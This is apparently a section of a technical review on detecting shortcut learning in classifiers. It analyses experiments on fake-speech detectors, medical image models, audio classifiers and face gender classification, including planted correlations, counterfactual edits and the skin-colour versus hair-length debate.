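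Counting changed answers can still miss a consistent effect. Paraphrases move scores up and down more or less at random, whereas a real effect may move all of them slightly in one direction. In a test with short biographies, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a clear bias that was rarely large enough to change the answer. Comparing the average signed change in score from the real edit with that from the sham edit, here the paraphrase, can reveal such a bias.

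If the effect of an edit can't be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase, that doesn't show the edited factor has no effect. Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase may alter the meaning, particularly in medical text. This can change the classifier's output, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. Some of their tests also used only 100 cases, which makes small effects harder to detect.

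### Inspecting the edits

Automatic checks can approve bad edits. In one of Alavi's experiments, a program learned to alter images, and CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, checked that the object was still recognisable. The program painted over the object, and CLIP accepted between 79% and 92% of those edits. A different editor damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of its accepted edits changed the background from land to water or the reverse. A small change in score after such edits would mostly reflect the editor's failure to change the background.

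People should therefore inspect a random sample of accepted edits, as the reviewer in *UNMASK* did, and record separately whether the nuisance factor changed, whether the label still holds and what else changed. Software can measure some other properties for every input, such as the number of spelling errors in a text or the loudness of speech in a recording. People are better at spotting changes that nobody thought to measure, but they may miss changes that affect a classifier, such as a texture left by a generator that is too faint to see. Inspection therefore can't replace a sham edit.

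Checking an edit also requires knowing how the input is processed afterwards. Elabid and Arar trim silence and then keep the middle four seconds of each recording. If a recording is still longer than four seconds after trimming, the edit mostly moves this window to a different part of the speech. They therefore analysed longer and shorter recordings from a second dataset separately. For models trained without silence, the effect of trimming was concentrated in the shorter recordings, where moving the window could not have caused it.

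### Varying the strength and comparing models

Applying an edit at several strengths can help separate the classifier's reliance on the nuisance from damage caused by the edit. Elabid and Arar trimmed the ends of recordings at three thresholds. The mildest removed a median of 1.17 seconds from genuine recordings, and the strictest removed a median of 1.64 seconds. For the three layers they tested at every threshold, trimming the test audio raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 10.2 percentage points at the mildest threshold and by 11.2 to 19.1 points at the strictest.

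The larger effect under the strict settings could mean that the mild setting left some of the shortcut in place, since the genuine recordings still had more silence than the fakes. But the strict settings also cut some of what the mild one treats as sound, so they may remove quiet speech too. The mild setting is therefore safer evidence that the detectors rely on silence, and the strict settings don't reliably show how much they rely on it.

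Added silence should be compared with the amount that occurs naturally in the data. In the test portion of ASVspoof 2019, the median leading silence is 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. Four seconds of silence is about five times the genuine median. A better experiment would lengthen the silence of the fakes in steps, from 0.05 to 0.77 seconds and beyond. If the detector learned a shortcut from the data, much of the change in score should appear by 0.77 seconds. A change that begins only at two or three seconds would suggest that the detector is reacting to unfamiliar inputs.

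The last check is to test a model that could not have learned the shortcut on the same edited data. Lost evidence and poor editing should harm this model too, so the difference between the two models' changes measures the shortcut better than either change alone. Elabid and Arar made this comparison using detectors trained on trimmed recordings. At the fourth layer, mild trimming of the test audio raised the equal error rate from 1.48% to 7.75% for the ordinary detector, and from 5.37% to 5.99% for the one trained on trimmed recordings. The edit itself seems to do little harm, and about 5.7 points of the ordinary detector's 6.3-point increase depend on what it learned in training.

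## Changing the training data to see whether a model takes a shortcut

Elabid and Arar compared detectors trained with and without silence, and traced reliance on silence to the training data. An investigator can test for reliance on other factors by removing a suspected correlation from the training data and checking whether the model stops relying on it, or by adding a correlation and checking whether the model starts to rely on it.

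### Susceptibility and reliance

Retraining produces a new model, so the result does not necessarily apply to the old one. Suppose a bank uses a detector of fake speech, and an investigator adds noise to every fake in the training data and trains a new detector with the same procedure. If the new detector treats noise as a sign of a fake, the training procedure is susceptible to noise, meaning that it readily produces models that rely on noise when noise is spuriously correlated with a class in the training data. The bank's detector may still ignore noise, because noise may not have been correlated with either class in its training data.

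Susceptibility to a shortcut depends on the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the learning rate and any random distortions that developers add to the training recordings. It can also vary between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so repeating the training several times is worthwhile.

An investigator learns more about the bank's detector by removing a correlation from the training data than by planting one. If a new detector trained the same way without the correlation doesn't respond to noise, the correlation is probably why the old detector relied on it. The investigator still has to edit the old detector's test inputs to show that it relies on noise at all.

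### Altering one class in training and in test

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues introduced a systematic way of planting correlations. They started from ASVspoof 2019 and altered either all or none of the recordings in each of four groups: the training fakes, the genuine training recordings, the test fakes and the genuine test recordings. They kept the labels, the number of recordings and the training settings the same. Sahidullah and colleagues, an overlapping group, later extended the method.

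They tried five alterations, one at a time:

- MP3 compression at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second
- white noise at a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 decibels, where noise is as strong as speech, and 30 decibels
- loudness normalisation, which multiplies the whole recording by a constant to reach a random target level
- non-speech blanking, which replaces a share of the pauses with digital silence
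- mu-law coding

The original configuration alters no data, and the fully altered one alters all of it. The mismatched configurations alter both classes, but only in training or only in test. The intensified configurations alter the same class in training and test, so the planted association holds. The inverted configurations alter one class in training and the other in test, so the association reverses. Sahidullah and colleagues also trained detectors on the original data and tested them with one class altered.

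The table below gives the EERs with added noise. The GMM is an older statistical detector based on Gaussian mixtures. The neural detector is AASIST, trained with RawBoost, which adds random distortions to the training recordings. Its EER on the original data comes from *Beyond Silence* (2024), by Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues.

| Configuration | Noise in training | Noise in test | GMM | Neural |
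|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 7.92% | 1.59% |
| Fully altered | Both classes | Both classes | 23.59% | 4.05% |
| Mismatched | Both classes | None | 43.51% | 3.50% |
| Mismatched | None | Both classes | 52.55% | 14.71% |
| Intensified | Genuine | Genuine | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| Intensified | Fakes | Fakes | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Inverted | Genuine | Fakes | 99.98% | 99.82% |
| Inverted | Fakes | Genuine | 99.99% | 99.95% |
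| One class in test only | None | Fakes | 21.06% | 1.06% |
| One class in test only | None | Genuine | 32.28% | 13.27% |

Adding noise to both classes makes the task harder, as the fully altered configuration shows, but adding it to only one class makes the task almost trivial. The neural detector's EER then falls to between 0.01% and 0.22%, lower than on the original recordings, so the detector must be using the noise. When the association between noise and class reverses, the EER rises above 99.8%. Domain shift cannot explain this rise, because unfamiliar noise in both classes raises the EER only to 14.71%.

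An EER that high means the noise outweighs everything the detector has learned about voices. Noise predicted the label perfectly in training, so a detector could fit every example without using the voice. The experiment therefore shows which of two equally successful rules the training procedure produces, but not what it would produce if the correlation were weaker.

### Comparing detectors on the same test recordings

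The intensified and inverted configurations can also be regrouped so that the test recordings are the same and only the training differs. In the table below, the genuine test recordings have the alteration and the test fakes do not.

| Alteration | Neural, original training | Neural, genuine altered in training | Neural, fakes altered in training | GMM, original training | GMM, genuine altered in training | GMM, fakes altered in training |
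|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 3.96% | 0.88% | 36.03% | 61.26% | 0.00% | 97.85% |
| Noise | 13.27% | 0.22% | 99.95% | 32.28% | 0.00% | 99.99% |
| Loudness | 2.38% | 2.20% | 9.88% | 8.32% | 7.61% | 9.00% |
| Non-speech | 1.82% | 1.33% | 27.06% | 87.18% | 2.40% | 90.53% |
| Mu-law | 1.60% | 1.98% | 1.64% | 12.92% | 0.41% | 82.02% |

The detector trained on the original data is an important baseline. When the genuine test recordings have blank pauses from non-speech blanking, the GMM's EER is 90.53% after training with the planted association and 87.18% after training on the original data. The planted association therefore adds little, because the original data had apparently already led the GMM to treat blank pauses as a sign of a fake. The evidence that the GMM learned a planted association is much better when the test fakes have the blank pauses instead. Its EER is then 1.82% with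 original training and 81.67% after training on blanked genuine recordings.

Loudness has little effect on the GMM, whose EER stays between 7.6% and 9.0% whether the association holds or reverses. The neural detector is more susceptible, with an EER of 1.3% to 2.2% when the association holds and 7.8% to 9.9% when it reverses. This effect is small compared with that of noise, but the EER under reversal is still five or six times the EER on the original data.

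Both papers conclude that neural detectors respond more strongly when the training fakes have the alteration than when the genuine recordings do. In the later results, the evidence for this comes mainly from non-speech blanking, where the inverted EERs are 27.06% and 1.90%. For the other four alterations, the two inverted EERs differ by about two percentage points or less. The two inverted configurations also use different test recordings, so training may not explain all of the large difference for non-speech blanking.

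### How far the average scores move

To see how each class's scores moved, Shim and colleagues used a simple form of the mixed-effects regression:

s = μ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₀Δ₀ + ε

As before, y is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for fakes. Δ₁ is 1 if the test recording's treatment differs from that of the genuine training recordings, and 0 if it matches. Δ₀ is the same comparison with the training fakes. The researchers set β₀ = β and β₁ = −β, so a recording gains β if its treatment differs from that of the training fakes and loses β if it differs from that of the genuine training recordings.

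1. In an intensified configuration, a genuine test recording matches the genuine training recordings and differs from the training fakes. Its mean score is μ + d + β. For a fake, the mean is μ − β. The difference between the classes is d + 2β.
2. In an inverted configuration, a genuine test recording matches the training fakes instead. Its mean score is μ + d − β, and the mean for a fake is μ + β. The difference is d − 2β.

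For the GMM with noise, d is 0.120 and β is 0.533. The difference between the genuine and fake scores is therefore 1.186 in the intensified configurations and −0.946 in the inverted ones, where the fakes score higher than the genuine recordings.

The sizes are much less reliable. The regression assumes normally distributed scores with a residual variance of 0.771, or a standard deviation σ of 0.878. The formula Φ(−D/2σ) converts each difference D into an EER.

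| Configuration | Fitted difference | Implied EER | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.120 | 47% | 7.92% |
| Intensified | 1.186 | 25% | 0.00% to 0.01% |
| Inverted | −0.946 | 70% | 99.98% to 99.99% |

Much of this discrepancy arises because the researchers standardised the scores in each configuration to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, although the classes were very unequal in size. Let q be the share of genuine recordings in the test. The published intercepts and class coefficients imply that q is about 0.103. If the class means are D apart, the standardised fakes average −qD, close to zero, and the genuine recordings average (1 − q)D, far from it. The regression has to describe both displacements with one β, and least squares weights them by class size:

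β = (1 − q)·qD + q·(1 − q)D = 2q(1 − q)D

For β = 0.533, this gives a mean absolute difference of about 2.9 across the intensified and inverted configurations, whereas the regression gives 2β, or 1.07. With a difference of 2.9, the standard deviation within each class is only about 0.48, and the implied EER is about 0.1%, close to the measured values. The same reasoning reproduces the published residual variance of 0.771.

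The coefficient d greatly understates how well the GMM separates unaltered recordings in the original configuration. It is an average over all five configurations in the regression, and the large positive and negative differences in the other four nearly cancel.

Standardisation also limits how large β can be. With 10.3% genuine recordings, the class means cannot be more than about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so β cannot exceed about 0.61. If the classes were the same size, the limit would be 1. Coefficients from test sets with different proportions of fakes are therefore not directly comparable, and a coefficient near the limit cannot rise much even if reliance increases.

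Sahidullah and colleagues report the same neural coefficients as those from 2023, which describe a light version of AASIST without RawBoost. The coefficient of 0.236 for mu-law coding therefore describes a different detector from the one whose EER barely changed with that coding.

### Why the regression misses the effect of a mismatch

In a mismatched configuration, every test recording differs in treatment from both classes of training recordings. The regression adds β − β = 0 to every score. Even if β₁ and β₀ could take any values, it would add the same amount to both classes, so the difference between the class means would remain d. The regression also predicts a difference of d for the fully altered configuration, where Δ₁ and Δ₀ are both zero.

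Yet the GMM's EER rises from 7.92% on the original data to 23.59% when all recordings contain noise, to 43.51% when only the training recordings do, and to 52.55% when only the test recordings do. Suppose clean genuine recordings score 2 on average and clean fakes score 0. Noise that hides half of the evidence might lower the genuine average to 1 and leave the fakes at 0. Adding a constant to the scores of both classes can't narrow the gap between their averages in this way. Noise can also raise the EER by widening the spread of scores, even if neither average changes.

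An interaction term between class and mismatch would let the difference between classes change with mismatch, and a separate residual variance for each configuration would let the spread of scores change. Fitting the raw scores instead of standardising them within each configuration would also preserve any shift that affects all scores equally, which matters for a detector with a fixed threshold. The published regression included only the original, intensified and inverted configurations, so its prediction for a mismatch was an extrapolation.

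### Altering only the training data

*Beyond Silence* altered the training recordings of one class and left all the test recordings unchanged. The table below compares its results with those of Sahidullah and colleagues, who trained the same type of detector with the alteration in both classes.

| Alteration | Both classes in training | Genuine only | Fakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 2.31% | 16.21% | 3.68% |
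| Noise | 3.50% | 71.02% | 15.48% |
| Loudness | 2.31% | 13.05% | 1.82% |

Training on noise in both classes did little harm, so the much higher EERs after one-sided training come from the association between noise and class. The harm was much greater when the genuine recordings had the noise. A detector that has learned to associate noise with genuine speech should give low scores to clean test recordings of both classes, which would bring the EER towards 50%. For the EER to exceed 50%, the detector must also rank many fakes above genuine recordings. *Beyond Silence* suggests that poor sound quality is already associated with fakes in the original data. If the test fakes are slightly noisier, the detector would rank them higher, which could explain the 71% EER.

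Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, compared two detectors to study watermarks, the inaudible signals that some speech generators add to make their output identifiable. They trained one detector on the ordinary ASVspoof 2019 data and the other on the same data with a watermark in every fake, then tested both on genuine recordings with a watermark and fakes without one. Averaged over three training runs, the EER was 16.4% for the first detector and 74.6% for the second. The paper summarises this as an increase from 16% to 75% caused by marking real voices, but both detectors were tested on the same recordings, so the difference is the effect of the training data.

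### What makes a training procedure susceptible

A perfect correlation in the training data produced nearly complete reliance on noise but only a small response to loudness. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) helps to explain such differences by distinguishing predictivity, which is how well a feature predicts the label, from availability, which is whatever makes a model more likely to use the feature than its predictivity alone would suggest. In experiments that varied both, non-linear models were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and deeper networks more than shallow ones.

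The weak response to loudness may be due to low availability or low predictivity. Whether a recording was normalised predicts the label perfectly, but the detector receives only the sound. If the random target levels overlap with the natural levels, a normalised recording may be indistinguishable from an untouched one. White noise is easier to detect. Before calling a procedure resistant to an alteration, an investigator should therefore train a small classifier to tell altered recordings from unaltered ones. If the classifier fails, the detector may never have received a usable shortcut.

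Adding random distortions to the training data can also change how susceptible a model is to a shortcut. In the 2023 study, neural detectors had inverted EERs of 42% and 49% with mu-law coding, compared with about 2% for AASIST with RawBoost. The paper reports identical EERs for its two neural detectors, so one of the columns is probably a copying error, but neither detector appears to have used RawBoost. RawBoost's distortions may have made the faint traces of the coding less useful, but they did not stop the detector from relying on noise.

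*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared architectures by adding a white 4 × 4 pixel patch to every training image, in a different position for each class. The experiments used four standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patches but much lower on images without them. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, with simple fully connected networks in between. It also grew with higher learning rates and longer training.

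Images without patches differ from the ones these networks were trained on, so part of the drop could be due to domain shift. Suhail and Sethi could have separated this effect from reliance on the patches by moving each patch to the position associated with another class. A network that relied on the patches would then predict that other class, whereas one affected only by domain shift would make more varied errors.

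Natural correlations are rarely perfect, so it is useful to vary their strength. Sahidullah and colleagues varied the share of altered recordings only in the test data, to save computing time. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) varied the training data, selecting X-rays so that the view from which they were taken predicted the label to different degrees. It then used an image generator to change the view in test images. These edits changed a larger share of predictions when the training data was more biased, while the share changed by ordinary, non-generative alterations stayed flat. Combining the two methods is especially informative because the researchers know how strong they made the correlation and can measure the model's reliance on it by comparing predictions before and after each edit.

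*SpurAudio* (2026) found a similar relationship in few-shot audio classification, where a model learns from only one or five examples of each class. The more closely the background sound was associated with the class, the more accuracy fell when the association broke. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applied the design to text. It trained classifiers on two datasets in which a planted shortcut had different strengths, then tested them on examples where the shortcut always pointed to the wrong label. Its datasets also differed in how the correlation arose. For example, the label might determine the shortcut, or a selection rule might link the two.

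### Selecting examples instead of altering them

Planted noise and white patches are easy to control but may be unlike the shortcuts in real data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used sounds that occur together naturally, such as applause and laughter. For each of five target sounds, they built a clean dataset without the accompanying sound and a biased one in which every clip of the target sound also contained the accompanying sound. The other four classes used the same clips in both datasets. They trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on clips with and without the accompanying sound.

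Each score below is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. The last column, calculated from the others, is the biased classifier's gain from the accompanying sound minus the clean classifier's gain.

| Target and accompanying sound | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, biased test | Biased training, clean test | Biased training, biased test | Difference in gains |
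|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.943 | 0.173 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.029 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.713 | 0.889 | 0.093 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.897 | 0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.847 | 0.268 |

Bolaños and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing each biased classifier's results on the two tests. The classifiers did significantly better with the accompanying sound for every pair except dog and clock (p = 0.433). The researchers argue that this comparison isolates the effect of the accompanying sound. But they used different clips for the two tests instead of adding laughter to existing clips of applause, so the clips may also differ in other ways.

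The clean classifier for birds scored 0.083 higher on clips with wind, although it had never learned to associate wind with birds, so those clips may be easier. Subtracting this gain reduces the apparent effect of wind on the biased classifier from 0.176 to 0.093. Laughter made applause harder for the clean classifier to recognise, so the biased classifier's gain of 0.075 understates what it learned from laughter.

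Bolaños and colleagues call the dog and clock pair a negative control, but they gave it that label because of its result, not because they had a prior reason to expect no effect. It is better described as a pair for which they found no evidence of a shortcut. They could have missed a small effect, because they tested on only about 50 clips per class and trained one classifier on each dataset. If there is no effect, a possible reason is that ticking is faint next to barking.

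### Removing a correlation

When the suspected correlation is already in the training data, the informative test is to remove it, change nothing else, and retrain. Rubio and colleagues attribute the difference between their RB and DA detectors to trimming non-speech from the DA training data. But the DA procedure also added echoes and background noise, simulated telephone codecs, and masked parts of the recordings, any of which could have changed the response to added silence. Training a third detector with every DA alteration except trimming would show how much trimming contributed.

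They also trained a version of RB-19 in which the large pretrained speech model, XLS-R, stayed fixed. Adding four seconds of silence to the start of the fakes raised this version's detection cost from 0.109 to about 0.26, roughly the same as the ordinary RB-19 reached. Adjusting XLS-R greatly improved performance on ordinary recordings but made almost no difference on the padded ones.

### Shortcut testing for age in medical images

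Removing a correlation may be undesirable when the factor is partly relevant. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a medical model may legitimately use it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The paper tests for this by training many versions of a model that encode different amounts of information about age.

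1. The network has a shared part, which processes the image, and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. During training, the investigators multiply the learning signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared part represent age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age.
3. They then freeze the shared part and train a simple linear model to predict age from it. A larger average error means that the shared part contains less information about age.
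4. They measure how steeply the disease detection rate and the false alarm rate change with age. The average steepness is their measure of unfairness.
5. They calculate the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness across all versions. A negative correlation means that versions with less information about age are fairer, which they take as a sign of a shortcut.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained five models with each of 25 factors, 125 in total, to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They also created two training sets by leaving out selected patients, which required no image editing. The biased set had a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and the balanced set had almost none. They applied the same test to a model that recognises skin conditions, with acne as the condition of interest.

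| Training data | Difference in mean age | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | About zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results change with the correlation in the training data, as they should if the method detects shortcuts. Balancing the data removed the sign of a shortcut without reducing performance (the AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data).

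How much a model encoded about age did not determine how unfair it was. Among models from which age could be predicted with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

Brown and colleagues found no clear shortcut for acne, although the model contained a lot of information about age and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. They suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence against a shortcut is weak. The correlation for acne, −0.177, is close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

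The method measures fairness rather than reliance itself, so it can miss a model that relies on age without making its error rates vary more with age. Brown and colleagues say that it detects whether shortcut learning is present in a training setup but doesn't measure how strong it is. It also needs the 25 factors to produce a wide range of age information. Otherwise, random differences between training runs can obscure the relationship.

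## When the observational and interventional results disagree

An experiment on edited inputs can contradict a comparison of groups in existing data, even when both test the same classifier. In a well-known example, programs that label a face as a woman's or a man's made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women when tested on photographs of politicians. When researchers varied the skin colour of computer-generated faces, the error rate barely changed.

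### Errors on photographs of parliamentarians

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It has similar numbers of women and men, and of light-skinned and dark-skinned people. They tested three commercial classifiers on it, and all three were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for any other group.

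In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues collected 1,204 similar portraits and retested IBM's classifier. It labelled 82.5% of dark-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5% of light-skinned women, 99.3% of dark-skinned men and 99.5% of light-skinned men.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, trained two classifiers with the standard ResNet-50 architecture. They trained one on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. On a replica of the parliamentary benchmark, both made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. The researchers then tested both classifiers on generated faces.

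### Grids of generated faces

The faces came from StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers, called a vector, into a realistic portrait.

1. The researchers generated 5,000 random faces and paid online workers to rate each one's perceived gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smile.
2. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the vector. The model's coefficients give a direction in which to move the vector to change that attribute.
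3. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it would not affect the predictions for the other attributes. Before this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
4. They moved a random vector to a neutral point for gender, skin colour and hair length, then took steps from there along the three directions. Two values of each attribute give a grid of eight faces that should otherwise look alike. They made 1,000 grids.
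5. Workers rated all 8,000 new faces, with five ratings per attribute. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake, faces with ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length, and children and teenagers. This left 5,335 faces.

The raters' perception served as the true label, whatever the researchers had set the generator to produce. In one published grid, the researchers set the generator to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the correct classification was "man".

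The ratings also recorded changes that nobody had intended, and the researchers adjusted for these with a logistic regression. If p is the probability that the classifier mislabels a face, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the raters saw a certain property, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the change in the log-odds of an error when that property is present and the other sixteen variables stay the same.

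For both classifiers, gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age affected the errors, and the coefficient for skin colour was negligible. Short hair led to more errors on women. Among long-haired women, errors did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. The CelebA classifier often misclassified baby boys as girls, which is one reason the researchers left children out of the main analysis.

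### How much hair length explains

Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length probably explains the conflict. In the parliamentary portraits, dark-skinned women more often have short hair, so a classifier that uses short hair as evidence that someone is a man will make more errors on them even if it doesn't use skin colour.

Muthukumar and colleagues had noticed the same correlation and labelled each woman's hair as short or long. Their results for IBM's classifier allow a rough check of the explanation.

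| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Weighting the accuracy for each hair length by its share of the group gives 79.8% for dark-skinned women and 95.1% for light-skinned women, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. These figures are about three points below the overall accuracies in the same paper, so some of the published numbers must be slightly wrong. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair and the accuracy for each hair length stayed the same, their overall accuracy would rise to 84.2%, so hair length would account for 4.4 of the 15.4 points. If the light-skinned women had the dark-skinned women's mix of hair lengths instead, hair length would account for 2.5 points.

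On this evidence, most of the gap remains among women with the same hair length. However, dividing hair into short and long is crude. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark as having short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues describe 46% of them that way, so the two teams must have defined "short" differently. If "short" covers everything from cropped to chin-length hair, the dark-skinned women in that category may have had shorter hair on average than the light-skinned women, and the calculation would then understate the effect of hair.

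Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The one that used features from an IBM system was correct for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. They conclude that hair length is not the driver of the gap. The result shows that a gap can arise without information about hair. It can't show whether the original classifier relied on hair, because a classifier trained without hair has to use other features.

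### Changing skin colour in real photographs

The finding about skin colour has better support, because Muthukumar and colleagues obtained a similar result by editing the real portraits. They used two methods to lighten or darken the skin. The first shifted the brightness of all skin pixels by the same amount. The second reshaped the distribution of brightness to match a target, and looked more realistic. IBM's classifier scores faces from 0 (woman) to 1 (man).

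| Edit | 95% confidence interval for the mean change in score |
|---|---|
| Lightening dark-skinned women, simple shift | −0.013 to 0.015 |
| Lightening dark-skinned women, realistic edit | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Darkening light-skinned women, simple shift | −0.010 to 0.001 |
| Darkening light-skinned women, realistic edit | −0.035 to 0.016 |

Muthukumar and colleagues call the effect of skin type minimal, which fits the averages but is a little too strong for the realistic edit. Lightening moved the scores of dark-skinned women towards "woman" by about 0.04, and nine of the 212 women went from a wrong label to a correct one. Those nine were about a quarter of the women the classifier had mislabelled. The count leaves out any women whose labels went from correct to wrong, so the net improvement may be smaller.

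Both studies changed the shade of the skin, but the groups in the benchmark differ in more than shade. Nearly all of its dark-skinned people are of African descent, and they may also differ from the Europeans in facial structure, makeup and clothing. A classifier trained mostly on European faces could do badly on African women because of their face shape, and lightening their skin would not help. Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks are responsible. Their evidence is only suggestive for IBM's classifier, because they used a simpler classifier of their own and searched for the smallest part of each image that was enough for a prediction.

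### Errors from the generator and the raters

StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on photographs of white faces, and Balakrishnan and colleagues say they cannot tell which kinds of face it fails to produce. If it mainly darkens the skin of European-looking faces, the grids contain few faces of the kind the classifiers get wrong.

The generator also made unrequested changes. When the researchers lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. Long hair should make a classifier more likely to mistake a man for a woman, and a beard should make it less likely. The researchers suggest this as a reason why hair length seemed to have little effect on men. Regression can separate the two effects because the raters recorded facial hair. They did not record earrings, which the generator tended to add when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Earrings could help the classifier recognise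 these women and so hide a real disadvantage of dark skin.

The raters' judgements typically varied by less than one level on each scale. But raters can agree with each other and still share the classifier's bias. Suppose the generator produces 100 faces meant as dark-skinned women, the classifier labels 20 of them as men, and the raters also see 15 of those 20 as men. Those 15 count as correctly classified men, so the classifier's measured error rate on dark-skinned women is 5 out of 85, or 6%, instead of 20%.

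The regression is also a poor test of the original finding, which was about women, because it has a single skin-colour coefficient for both sexes. If dark skin made the classifier slightly more likely to label any face male, errors would rise for women and fall for men, and the coefficient could be about zero. The separate comparisons of women and men are better evidence, and they also showed no consistent effect of skin colour.

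The effect of gender depends partly on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, both classifiers made more errors on women. Raising it to 0.8 minimised total errors. Analysing the scores themselves would have distinguished a general tendency to answer "man" from difficulty telling the sexes apart.

### What the disparity means for the people affected

Changing only a person's skin tone probably has a small average effect on these classifiers, since two studies that edited different images in different ways both found this. The claim that hair length explains the rest is much less well supported.

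The disparity in the photographs is real under either claim. IBM's classifier mislabelled 17.5% of the dark-skinned women and 1.5% of the light-skinned ones. A mislabelled woman is affected in the same way whether the cause was her skin, her hair or the shape of her face. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that such comparisons give useful information about the population tested, but warn against extending them to other populations, because middle-aged politicians from Scandinavia and Africa do not represent, for example, the population of the United States.

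The right fix depends on the cause. The results from the photographs support adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the grids support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Retraining a classifier on each version of the data would show which helps more, but the table of hair lengths suggests that the second fix would leave much of the gap.

### Later work on face recognition

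*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied a similar method to face recognition, where a model decides whether two images show the same person. From each of 100 starting faces, the researchers generated six faces, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian), then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each. Nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements and used the average of the other five as the true label.

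All three models made the fewest errors on white faces. When the images in a pair differed in age, all three did worst on Black men. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one found racial differences, but it used a different task and a different intervention. Moving a face along the generator's direction for race can change its structure as well as its colour.

The generator could still be partly responsible. If it produces less varied Black faces, two different Black people will look more alike and a model will confuse them more often. The raters found the pairs about equally similar in every group, which is some evidence against this. Liang and colleagues also used an existing classifier to find the directions for race and gender. The 2020 study had generally avoided doing this because the classifier's biases could affect the generated faces.

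*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) accepts hairstyle as one of the main reasons why gender classification and face recognition work less well for women. Testing such explanations on real photographs requires accurate labels for hair, and *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) shows how labels can fail. Its combination of two commercial programs for detecting facial hair correctly recognised 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. It made no mistakes on men with prominent facial hair. If each group had equal numbers of clean-shaven men and men with prominent facial hair, 16% of the white men labelled as having facial hair would be clean-shaven, compared with 40% of the African-American men. Even among men with the same label, the two groups would then differ in facial hair.

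### Noise and non-speech in fake-speech detection

Sahidullah and colleagues used both interventional and observational evidence to study fake speech detection, and the two gave different rankings of the nuisance factors. When they altered the training data, the neural detector's coefficient was 0.598 for noise and 0.089 for non-speech. In the existing data, non-speech had much larger coefficients than noise, and from this they conclude that non-speech influences the scores more strongly.

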